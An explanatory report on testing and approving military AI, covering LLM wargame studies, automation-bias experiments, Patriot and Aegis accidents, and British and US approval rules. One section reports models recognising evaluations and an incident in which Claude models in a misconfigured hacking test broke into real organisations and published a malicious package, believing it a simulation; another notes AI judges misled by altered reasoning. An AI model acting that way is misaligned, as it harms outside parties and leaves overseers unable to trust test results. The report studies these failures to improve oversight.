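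These experiments cannot show what a model would recommend to a real headquarters. Touchent built his game so that launching always won and the rival could never retaliate. Some of Payne's scenarios said an opportunity might not come again, and his instructions described one leader as unpredictable. Jensen and colleagues offered fixed options, and when they added "none of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation instead. Neither they nor Payne gave people the same test, so nobody knows whether officers would have done better. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which also sets models against one another, says it draws no direct conclusions about how states behave.

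None of these experiments used a system that an armed force had configured with its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues think such a system may behave differently and want it tested separately. The findings are better evidence about how to test AI systems than about how they would behave in war. If a deadline, a change of language or repetition can reverse an answer, one successful demonstration is very weak evidence of how a system will behave in later use.

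### When the test gives itself away

A model may also recognise a test, so a good score might describe how it behaves when it expects to be graded. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario it is in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its models, warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be read alongside signs that the model recognises evaluations.

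The opposite mistake, taking a real setting for a simulation, has already caused damage. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, three of which it had first disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Testers had given Claude models hacking exercises and told them they had no internet access. A set-up error had left the models connected, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real.

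Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, and it says that designing tests that represent real use is an open research problem. The models were running without the safeguards used in released versions, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The testers were wrong about what the agent could reach, and for a military tester that error in the set-up matters as much as the model's conduct.

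### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". They propose ten narrower claims that it might support once the methods mature:

| Group | Claim | One way to gather evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | The agent has one stated role in a stated setting | Sample scenarios from the declared conditions |
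| | Testers can recognise a bad plan even when its result looks good | Review each step |
| | Software checks high-consequence actions before they take effect | Place a checker between the model and its tools |
| Stability | Testers can tell a real change from ordinary variation | Repeat one task from the same starting point |
| | They can find the cause and judge whether the change was justified | Alter one item in memory and run the task again |
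| | Corrections reach everything that depends on a wrong fact, in time | Trace every summary and copy made from it |
| Composability | Testers have evidence for the whole team of agents | Test the team in several arrangements |
| | They can observe what the agents pass to each other | Distort messages and watch the effect |
| | They can trace a failure to its origin | Plant known faults and follow them |
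| | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team | Monitor the team's behaviour for drift |

The study makes no claims about supervisability. Showing that officers can really control an agent requires experiments with people, which it did not cover, and a measured baseline for the agent's own behaviour.

**Bounded missions** give an agent an operational design domain, like those set for self-driving cars. The army might approve the border agent only to produce patrol options for one brigade, using four named data feeds. This is probably the most useful remedy, because the others all need a stated mission to measure against. But an enemy will deliberately try to push an agent outside its domain, whereas weather does this to a car only by chance.

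**Judging whole sequences of actions** can reveal when an agent reached a sensible answer by using a forbidden database. People can review only a limited number of steps, so developers increasingly use another AI model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that these judges are not yet dependable. In the first benchmark with expert labels, no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording the marking instructions without changing their meaning altered verdicts. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the rate of wrongly favourable verdicts by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues would use AI judges to decide which runs a person should examine, but not to certify a system.

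**Executable constraints** are rules that software enforces when the model's output would become an action. For example, a rule could block any reassignment of the unit protecting an attack until the commander approves it. The rule works regardless of how the agent arrived at the reassignment, which makes it stronger evidence than a good test score. But most of what a commander wants is less precise. "Do not weaken the main attack" is a clear order to an officer, but it is hard to turn into a condition that software can check.

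**Measured run-to-run variation** gives a range instead of a single result. Testers repeat the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record how much the sequences of actions differ. Monitors can then raise an alarm when the deployed agent moves outside that range. Even when the average is acceptable, the agent can be severely unstable on particular tasks. The range also depends on the starting memory, so one measured on a fresh agent may not fit an agent with three months of notes. Nor does an alarm identify the cause, because an agent that reorders its priorities in response to new intelligence can look exactly like one that has misread its orders.

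**Staged fielding** gathers evidence that can only come from using the system. The army might begin with exercises, then let one headquarters use the border agent while staff still do the same work themselves, and extend the agent's role only if its results keep matching theirs. Richard and colleagues describe fielding an agent as a decision that the responsible authority has to keep making. Each stage takes time, which is hard to reconcile with a programme that promises results on aggressive timelines. Staged fielding also depends on monitoring, and Richard and colleagues report that few deployed systems have the means to detect drift in service.

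**An expiry date and an owner** deal with the uncertainty that remains. Approval for the border agent might lapse after 90 days, or sooner if the agent gains a data feed, a new model or another agent to delegate to. A named officer would then have to renew the approval on fresh evidence, restrict the agent or switch it off. Other fields have partial models for this, such as US medical device regulators' power to approve a limited range of future changes in advance. But nobody has yet established how much an agent's behaviour may change before new evidence is needed, so the 90 days would be a guess. The officer will also be under pressure to renew without new test results if an operation is under way.

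## Do operators rely on these systems too much or too little?

Tests of an AI system's outputs don't show how people will act on them. The vehicle-flagging tool could meet every target in its assurance case, and the brigade could still receive bad reports if analysts pass on false flags without looking at the picture or dismiss the flags that matter.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead an operator to follow wrong advice, or to miss something because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it performs better. Operators show both tendencies. Soldiers in recent experiments have mostly leaned towards distrust, but crews in combat have made fatal errors of both kinds.

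### Measuring calibrated trust

To measure whether an operator's trust is calibrated, testers need to know whether each piece of advice was right and what the operator did with it. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 objects on a training range that an AI system has flagged as military vehicles. The army knows which objects are military vehicles, and 80 of the flags are right.

| | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects |
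|---|---|---|
| Flag is right (80) | 64: correct use | 16: good advice wasted |
| Flag is wrong (20) | 16: error passed on | 4: error caught |

The analyst accepted 80 per cent of the flags, which matches the share that were right, but accepted right and wrong flags at the same rate, as someone choosing at random would. Only 68 of the 100 decisions were correct, whereas accepting every flag would have given 80. An analyst who could tell right flags from wrong ones would also accept 80 per cent but make no mistakes, so the acceptance rate alone does not show whether reliance is appropriate.

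Testers therefore need to measure separately how often operators accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise recommends that workplace tests measure both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave correct output alone. The overall share of correct decisions cannot replace these measures. On the border, where about 18 of every 317 flags are right, an analyst who rejected every flag would be correct 94 per cent of the time but would find no vehicles.

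Acceptance rates can overstate a tool's influence because they include analysts who would have spotted the vehicle without the flag. Some experiments therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice and count how often people switch. This isolates the influence of the advice, but only when the person and the machine disagree. It also doesn't measure how analysts handle vehicles the tool misses, since they receive no advice about those. To measure that, testers would have to include vehicles in unflagged clips and count how many the analysts find.

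Response time is a hint of whether the analyst checked a flag at all. A quick acceptance may only mean that the picture was easy, so it is more useful to compare response times for right and wrong flags of similar difficulty. An analyst who spends three seconds on both right and wrong flags is probably not noticing the difference.

Testers can also ask analysts how likely a flag is to be right. If the analysts are well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 flags they rate at 70 per cent will be right. General questions about trust are less informative. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers trusted AI more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, with some human control and under international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines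 uncritically, but a survey of attitudes cannot show what the same officers would do if they received a wrong recommendation and had a minute to decide.

In 2023 the Pentagon was setting up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness*. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes a metric for Pentagon testers that scores development work, such as whether end users helped write the requirements and whether the team planned for retraining. A high score would be evidence of good engineering practice, but not of how operators behave.

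### What the experiments found

The largest experiment on this question used members of the public. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was correct.

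People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know just enough to think they understand the technology.

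That explanation is plausible, but the curve includes every switch, even those to the right answer. Its upper end is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to someone else.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for skill at the task, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets also switched their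 answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, which made little difference to the comparison group.

The study cannot establish that West Point's training caused the difference. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers who started with much better practice scores, 77 per cent against 52.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The figure is probably much too high, because only about half the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The likely cause is that the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who identified an aircraft correctly, saw the AI confirm it and kept the answer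 would then count as having rejected the advice. The paper's count of 1,592 rounds is close to the total of about 1,560 rounds with AI advice that 702 people would have had, with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports no sign of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with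 clear limitations. The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence that they trust it too little, because preferring human sources is a mistake only if the AI is at least as accurate.

Australian trainee officers seem to have ignored AI-style labels when deciding whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees short films through the sight of a remote-controlled gun. In each film, a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached friendly troops. The labels were correct in some films, incorrect in others and absent from the rest. They made no statistically significant difference to how often participants chose correctly. With 81 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the researchers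 had told everyone beforehand that the labels might be wrong.

These experiments do not reproduce long use of a reliable tool. In the aircraft experiments the advice was right only half the time, and the West Point survey took about 12 minutes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An analyst who has seen a thousand correct flags in a row has little reason to check the next one. The experiments may therefore understate how much operators will rely on a tool with a good track record.

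### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot had such a reputation in 2003, when its crews shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis, the air-defence system on US Navy ships. Both systems can identify what their radars detect, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire automatically unless a person stops them. Their modes are closely matched, but the Army and the Navy taught their crews to use them differently.

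Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics found that training drilled crews by rote instead of exercising their judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing at a target it had misidentified.

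Heavy allied air traffic made such errors more likely. According to Defense Science Board figures that Brookings cites, allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days of the war, while Patriot batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks.

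Two of Patriot's 11 launches shot down allied aircraft, according to the news site Breaking Defense. The second shootdown came after the Army introduced measures to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each contact, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty. But crews who are ready to overrule a machine can also overrule it when it is right. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis had correctly identified the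 aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

Because the machines were so similar, doctrine and training probably explain much of the difference in how the crews treated them, but they do not explain why Patriot misidentified the aircraft. The comparison also does not show which service's approach is safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents in very different settings. The Navy manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it does not show what that crew had learned.

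Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) covers both cases and offers a rival explanation, which emphasises how armed forces acquire software. In another Patriot failure he describes, the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Better training in judgement would not have fixed the fault, but closer contact between the crews and the software developers might have.

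What the operators could see helps reconcile the accidents with the experiments. The Australian trainees could look at the person on the screen and judge for themselves, whereas Patriot crews had radar tracks, very little time and a system they had learned to trust. Analysts using the vehicle-flagging tool are closer to the trainees' position when the video is sharp, but closer to the Patriot crews' when a vehicle is a few grey pixels and forty more flags are waiting.

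### Explanations, warnings and training

Explanations are the most popular remedy for misplaced trust, but the evidence for them is discouraging. The vehicle-flagging tool, for example, might outline a turret and tracks to show why it flagged an object, which would give the analyst something to check. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. The human-AI teams were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

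Expertise does not seem to prevent misplaced reliance on AI. Slides published by IAPSAM, an association of risk-assessment specialists, summarise research in which accurate AI improved clinicians' diagnoses modestly and biased AI worsened them about three times as much. When the biased AI's output came with explanations, the clinicians' accuracy was still 9.1 percentage points below their starting level.

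In the Israeli experiments, giving participants more detailed information closed the gap between the AI and the human officers. The abstract describes this as more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. It could also be the effect Bansal and colleagues found, in which people accept more of an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether participants became better at rejecting the AI's mistakes.

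Language models make this question more pressing because they can write a fluent justification for a bad recommendation as easily as for a good one. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports growing research evidence that widespread use of these models can weaken people's thinking. The article found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how its AI tools affect the people who use them. A former senior military official suggested that the urgency of deployment might explain this.

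Confidence scores are simpler than explanations and worked as well in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. But they help only if they track accuracy, which the scores of the experimental Air Force program did not. The army could instead display how often the tool was right in tests under similar conditions, such as "60 per cent in this light". The West Point cadets did respond to information about testing, although in that experiment the information was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

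Adding warnings has a poor record. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Tesla added more prominent alerts in a recall of two million cars in December 2023, and by April 2024 the US road-safety regulator was investigating that update. When Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, so many alerts went off at once that the pilots struggled to recognise what was happening. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, who describe these cases, also report concern that automation had eroded the pilots' skills. That is a reason to have analysts regularly search video without the tool.

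Training on failures is more promising if it is specific. The Australian trainees were told only that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to disregard even the correct ones. Analysts would learn more from practising on clips in which the tool succeeds on open farmland and fails at dusk or under nets, with the right answer shown after each clip. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. For example, the screen could hide the tool's box until the analyst has marked what is in the image.

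Independent checking takes time, though. An analyst with one hour to check the 317 flags from 10,000 border clips has about 11 seconds for each. In the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which had both shorter deadlines and more heavily obscured aircraft. A commander could cap the number of flags each analyst checks per hour, and bring in more analysts or postpone some clips when the tool flags more than that.

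Such a limit makes the tool less attractive. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that 20 people in a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. If the same staff reviewed both, each target from the AI system would get less than a hundredth of the attention given to each target from the human-led process.

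### What a human approval is worth

Officials often answer worries about military AI by promising a "human in the loop", meaning a person must approve what the machine proposes. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that tools that reduce people's mental workload also encourage them to hand over their judgement. Balis and O'Neill similarly argued at RUSI in 2022 that insisting on human control was no longer an adequate response. They wanted commanders to have training and experience in how to trust an AI system, including when to challenge it.

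A person can still add a great deal. An analyst may know that a friendly convoy is using the road that morning, or notice children beside a vehicle that the tool has correctly identified. To contribute in this way, the person needs information the machine lacks, enough time to use it and the authority to refuse.

An assurance case that lists "analyst reviews every flag" as a control makes an assumption about how the analyst will behave, and that assumption has to be tested. When Boeing classified the hazard of the 737 Max's new flight-control software activating wrongly, it relied on assumptions about how pilots, who could override the software, would respond. Two of the airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after the software activated wrongly, and US investigators found that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions.

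Sometimes the commander is at fault rather than the operator. Early reports claimed that Israeli personnel had only seconds to review recommendations from Lavender, a system that searches for suspected combatants in Gaza. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think this is probably incorrect and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If a commander orders staff to act on every recommendation above a certain score, an operator who complies is following policy, so retraining that operator would not change how the system is used.

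Refusing the machine's advice also carries risks, even when it looks like the safe choice. In an earlier invented example, analysts missed 15 of every 100 vehicles when working alone and 10 when using the tool. A unit that distrusts the tool and works without it would miss five more vehicles in every 100, and one of them may be on its way to attack a patrol.

The value of an approval step therefore depends on how well the operator can tell the system's correct outputs from its errors, and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example of 100 flags, the analyst caught 4 false flags and rejected 16 true ones. That review does more good than harm only if passing on a false flag is more than four times as harmful as losing a true one. This may well be the case when a flag could lead to an air strike, but probably not when the army is counting traffic.

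## Why can one safety policy not cover every military use?

An army that has the vehicle-flagging tool may also use AI to answer soldiers' questions about pay, forecast demand for spare parts, recommend targets and shoot down incoming missiles. Rules strict enough for recommending targets would delay the pay chatbot for little benefit. A rule that a person must approve every action would make the missile interceptor useless.

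### Five uses compared

| Test | Personnel chatbot | Spare-parts forecast | Vehicle-flagging tool | Target recommendation | Automatic interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of an error | Wrong pay, a missed deadline | Grounded aircraft, wasted stock | A false report, a missed vehicle | Civilians killed, a threat left in place | A friendly aircraft shot down, a ship hit |
| Can people undo it? | Usually | Usually, in peacetime | Until someone acts on the report | Not after a strike | Not after impact |
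| Time to intervene | Days | Weeks | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to days | Seconds |
| Enemy interference | Stolen or altered records | Altered stock records | Nets, decoys, poisoned data | Decoys, planted reports | Decoys, jamming, mass attacks |
| Who is affected | Staff and families | Units awaiting parts | Patrols, people near the border | People at and near the target | Crews, passing aircraft |
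| Testability | High | High in peacetime | Fair in known conditions | Low | Fair, but live trials are costly |
| Cost of not using it | Longer queues | More shortages | More missed vehicles | Slower targeting | Possibly the ship |

The tests do not rank the five uses on a single scale from safe to dangerous. The interceptor and the target program can both kill people by mistake, but people have to control them at different moments.

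Suppose a missile appears 25 kilometres from a ship, which must fire before the missile comes within 10 kilometres. If the missile travels at 300 metres a second, the crew has 50 seconds. At 900 metres a second they have 17, and if eight missiles arrive together they have about two seconds for each. Nobody can make a considered decision in that time, but the crew can decide beforehand when to switch on automatic mode, which sector it covers, and what speed and height identify an object as a missile. A supervisor can also stop the system.

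Target recommendation usually allows more time for review than missile defence does. It also needs more review, because testers often cannot establish the right answer. Radar recordings can usually show whether an incoming object was a missile, but people may dispute for years whether a building was a command post on the night of a strike. If testers score a target recommendation program against earlier analysts' judgements, they measure how well it agrees with those analysts, including when the analysts were wrong.

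Risk also changes with the setting. Suppose the interceptor in automatic mode mistakes one in 10,000 friendly aircraft for a missile. If five friendly aircraft pass a lone ship each day, the software would make one such error every 2,000 days on average. Beside an air base with 1,000 flights a day, the same software would make one every ten days.

The office tools need different evidence. If the chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month and gets 2 per cent wrong, it misleads people 1,000 times a month. Most of those errors may be trivial, but if many are about parental leave, one group bears most of the harm, and the average error rate won't show it. Testers therefore need results by topic and by group, and staff need a way to get wrong answers corrected. The parts forecast is easier to check because planners can compare it with actual demand each month. But a model trained on peacetime data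 may order too few of the same part for every base when a war starts, so planners should also test it on records from past surges in demand.

How long a military can keep testing a tool depends partly on the harm of going without it. Delaying a pay office's chatbot by six months means longer queues, but a ship without automatic defences might be lost in that time. Urgency can justify accepting a larger risk but doesn't reduce the risk, so the risk owner should see the same evidence whether or not the need is urgent.

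These differences suggest the following requirements. The last column is a judgement, because the UK Ministry of Defence does not publish ratings for particular uses.

| Use | Main evidence | Human involvement | Likely level of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel chatbot | Sampled answers, by topic and group | Staff can reach a person, who makes any decision about a career | Local |
| Spare-parts forecast | Past demand, including surges | A planner checks unusual orders | Local |
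| Vehicle-flagging tool | Tests on the border and trials with analysts | An analyst checks the picture before reporting | Local for reports, higher if flags guide weapons |
| Target recommendation | Independent review of past cases, attempts to deceive it, trials with commanders | A commander has separate information, time and authority to refuse | Defence-wide or above |
| Automatic interceptor | Mass attacks, decoys and friendly traffic, mostly simulated, with live checks | People set limits beforehand and can stop it | Defence-wide or above |

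### How Britain matches approval to risk

The MOD uses this kind of comparison to set a project's approval route. Its directive JSP 936 requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of every project, and another whenever a material change in scope or outputs alters the risk. Assessors rate each use case as minor, moderate, major, severe or critical, based on the impact and likelihood of harm together.

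The organisation running a project can approve minor and moderate risks itself, and may delegate the decision. Major risks go to defence-wide bodies, such as the committee that approves investments. Critical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. The level of approval does not depend on a project's budget, so even a cheap tool can need a minister's approval if its risks are critical.

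The rating measures residual risk, which assumes that the controls are in place and work as intended. This rewards teams for reducing risk, but it also lets untested controls lower a rating. Suppose a target program would rate as critical without controls. Its developers list "an officer reviews every recommendation" as a control, and the rating falls to moderate. The decision then moves from the top of the ministry to the developers' own organisation. If officers approve recommendations out of habit, the risk was never moderate, and senior officials may never have seen the case. One solution would be to rate each project with and without its controls, and to use the higher rating until someone has tested the controls that account for the difference.

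AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, and AI in novel or contentious applications receive special attention. Project teams must refer these uses to the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit if the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. This condition weakens the safeguard, because even a weapon project might not be referred if its residual risk rating is low.

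JSP 936 also allows for differences in other ways:

- **Modes:** if a system has several modes or levels of autonomy, assessors must analyse its effect on people in each. An interceptor's manual mode cannot stand in for its automatic one.
- **Tailoring:** where a project cannot meet a requirement, the team must assess and manage the extra risk. The need to tailor does not remove the need to justify the gap.
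- **Exclusions:** the directive leaves out public search engines, predictive text on commercial phones, and common office tools whose output carries little risk. It includes language models in personnel applications, so the pay chatbot is covered.
- **Stopping:** if a system presents unacceptable ethical risks, its owners must halt development or use safely until they can manage those risks.

JSP 936's exclusion for office tools depends on how people use them. An assistant may fall outside the policy when it tidies meeting minutes, but it should be covered when it summarises intelligence for a strike.

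### Does it matter what a system does, or how?

The MOD refuses to publish lists of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not just what it does. A team can deliver the same concept well or badly, depending on choices made at any point in the system's life. The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver safely and ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that developers could make a given concept acceptable. It judges systems by whether they are under meaningful human control, exercised through human involvement that suits the context.

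A ban on all weapons that fire automatically would include the interceptors that serve as a ship's last defence against a mass attack, even though people can set tight limits on them in advance. A tool with a harmless-sounding purpose can still be unacceptable. For example, a personnel program could screen women out of promotion without anyone noticing.

The harm a military AI system can cause when its controls fail depends on what the system does. JSP 936 reflects this by giving physical force special attention. A prohibition is also easier for outsiders to check than a requirement for meaningful human control. A member of parliament can understand "no AI decides to launch a nuclear weapon" without reading a design file, but judging whether human control is meaningful takes access to the system, its operators and its records.

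A few absolute prohibitions are compatible with case-by-case assessment of everything else, and they make sense where no plausible benefit could justify the worst outcome. In June 2026 a US Senate committee proposed one in its draft defence bill, which would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft did not extend the ban to choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but a separate bill proposed doing so.

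### The American rule for autonomous weapons

US policy starts from a category of weapon. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), the current public text, applies whether or not a weapon uses AI.

Under its definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a given model that it finds in a valley is therefore autonomous, while one that steers itself to three tanks the operator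 picked on a screen is semi-autonomous.

The design of both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If they cannot complete an attack within the time and area their commander intended, they must stop or ask for further input. Both also need realistic tests against an enemy who adapts.

Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide both times, joined by the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Before development, they check that the design limits risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that adequate test plans exist. Before fielding, they need evidence from completed tests, a way to monitor changes in use, and proof that engineers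 can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended.

The main exemption from this review covers autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed bases against sudden or mass attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and the intended targets are objects. This is reasonable for a ship under missile attack, but the exemption depends on the intended target, and a weapon can hit something else. In 2003, Patriot crews defending against missiles shot down two allied aircraft.

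The directive would not necessarily require any of the five uses to go before the three officials. The chatbot and the parts forecast are not weapons. The border drones carry no arms, and the directive excludes unarmed platforms. The target program either falls outside the directive or counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs no senior review. The interceptor can qualify for the defensive exemption.

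### Where the directive stood in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and AI that people can control, and also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It rescinded the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the new memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command, with no outside regulator.

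The 90 days ended on 3 September. No replacement text appears to have become public by early December, although the department could have issued one without releasing it. The department was also still working out how to organise autonomous warfare. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on new guidance for a command that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

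Critics fear a weaker requirement for human judgement, and Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon AI memo from January "apparently removed" it. This overstates the evidence, because Liang still described the requirement as part of the directive that summer. The demand for speed in the memo could change how seriously programmes take the directive even if its wording stayed the same, but showing that would take evidence from the programmes.

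Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised more specific questions in a letter to Hegseth a week after the presidential order. He asked how the new rule would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by AI targeting recommendations, and what staff would work on reducing civilian harm. He also suggested that an enemy might deliberately trigger an accident to make an ally close its bases or airspace to US forces. A test programme that counts only technical failures would miss that risk.

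### What a legal review can settle

New weapons also need a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own rules require a legal review when the Pentagon acquires or modifies a weapon, including a semi-autonomous one. For weapons that need senior approval, lawyers carry out a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

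Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask, among other things, whether forces can direct it at a military target in the expected conditions, and they depend on testers for the answer. An interceptor that cannot tell a missile from an airliner might pass review for use in empty ocean but fail for use under a busy air route. If engineers later retrain its software, the weapon may behave differently than it did when it was approved, so the lawyers need to know about the update.

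An attack can still be unlawful after a favourable review, depending on who is nearby, what precautions the attackers take, and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Those facts change from hour to hour, so commanders have to judge them at the time.

It is less clear whether software that only recommends targets needs such a review. The words "means or method of warfare" are broad enough that a state could include it. A state has good reason to do so, because lawyers can then check whether the software systematically misclassifies, for example, schools as barracks before anyone uses it. A commander reviewing one target may have no way to see that flaw.

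### Software that shapes a strike without firing

Suppose a targeting program examines 1,000 buildings and shows a commander the 50 that it ranks highest. The commander studies each one and approves strikes on 40. A person has approved every strike, but only after the software narrowed the choice. Nobody has looked at the other 950 buildings, one of which may have been a more important target with no civilians nearby.

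The use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran made this problem urgent. Press reports said that US forces used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign. The reports described a general-purpose model inside a targeting system, with people still formally making the decisions.

Anthropic and Palantir, which supplies Maven, announced in 2024 that they would make Claude available to US defence and intelligence agencies. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes Maven as a system built for intelligence and targeting, and records that Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a formal programme in March 2026. Anthropic also had a public dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models.

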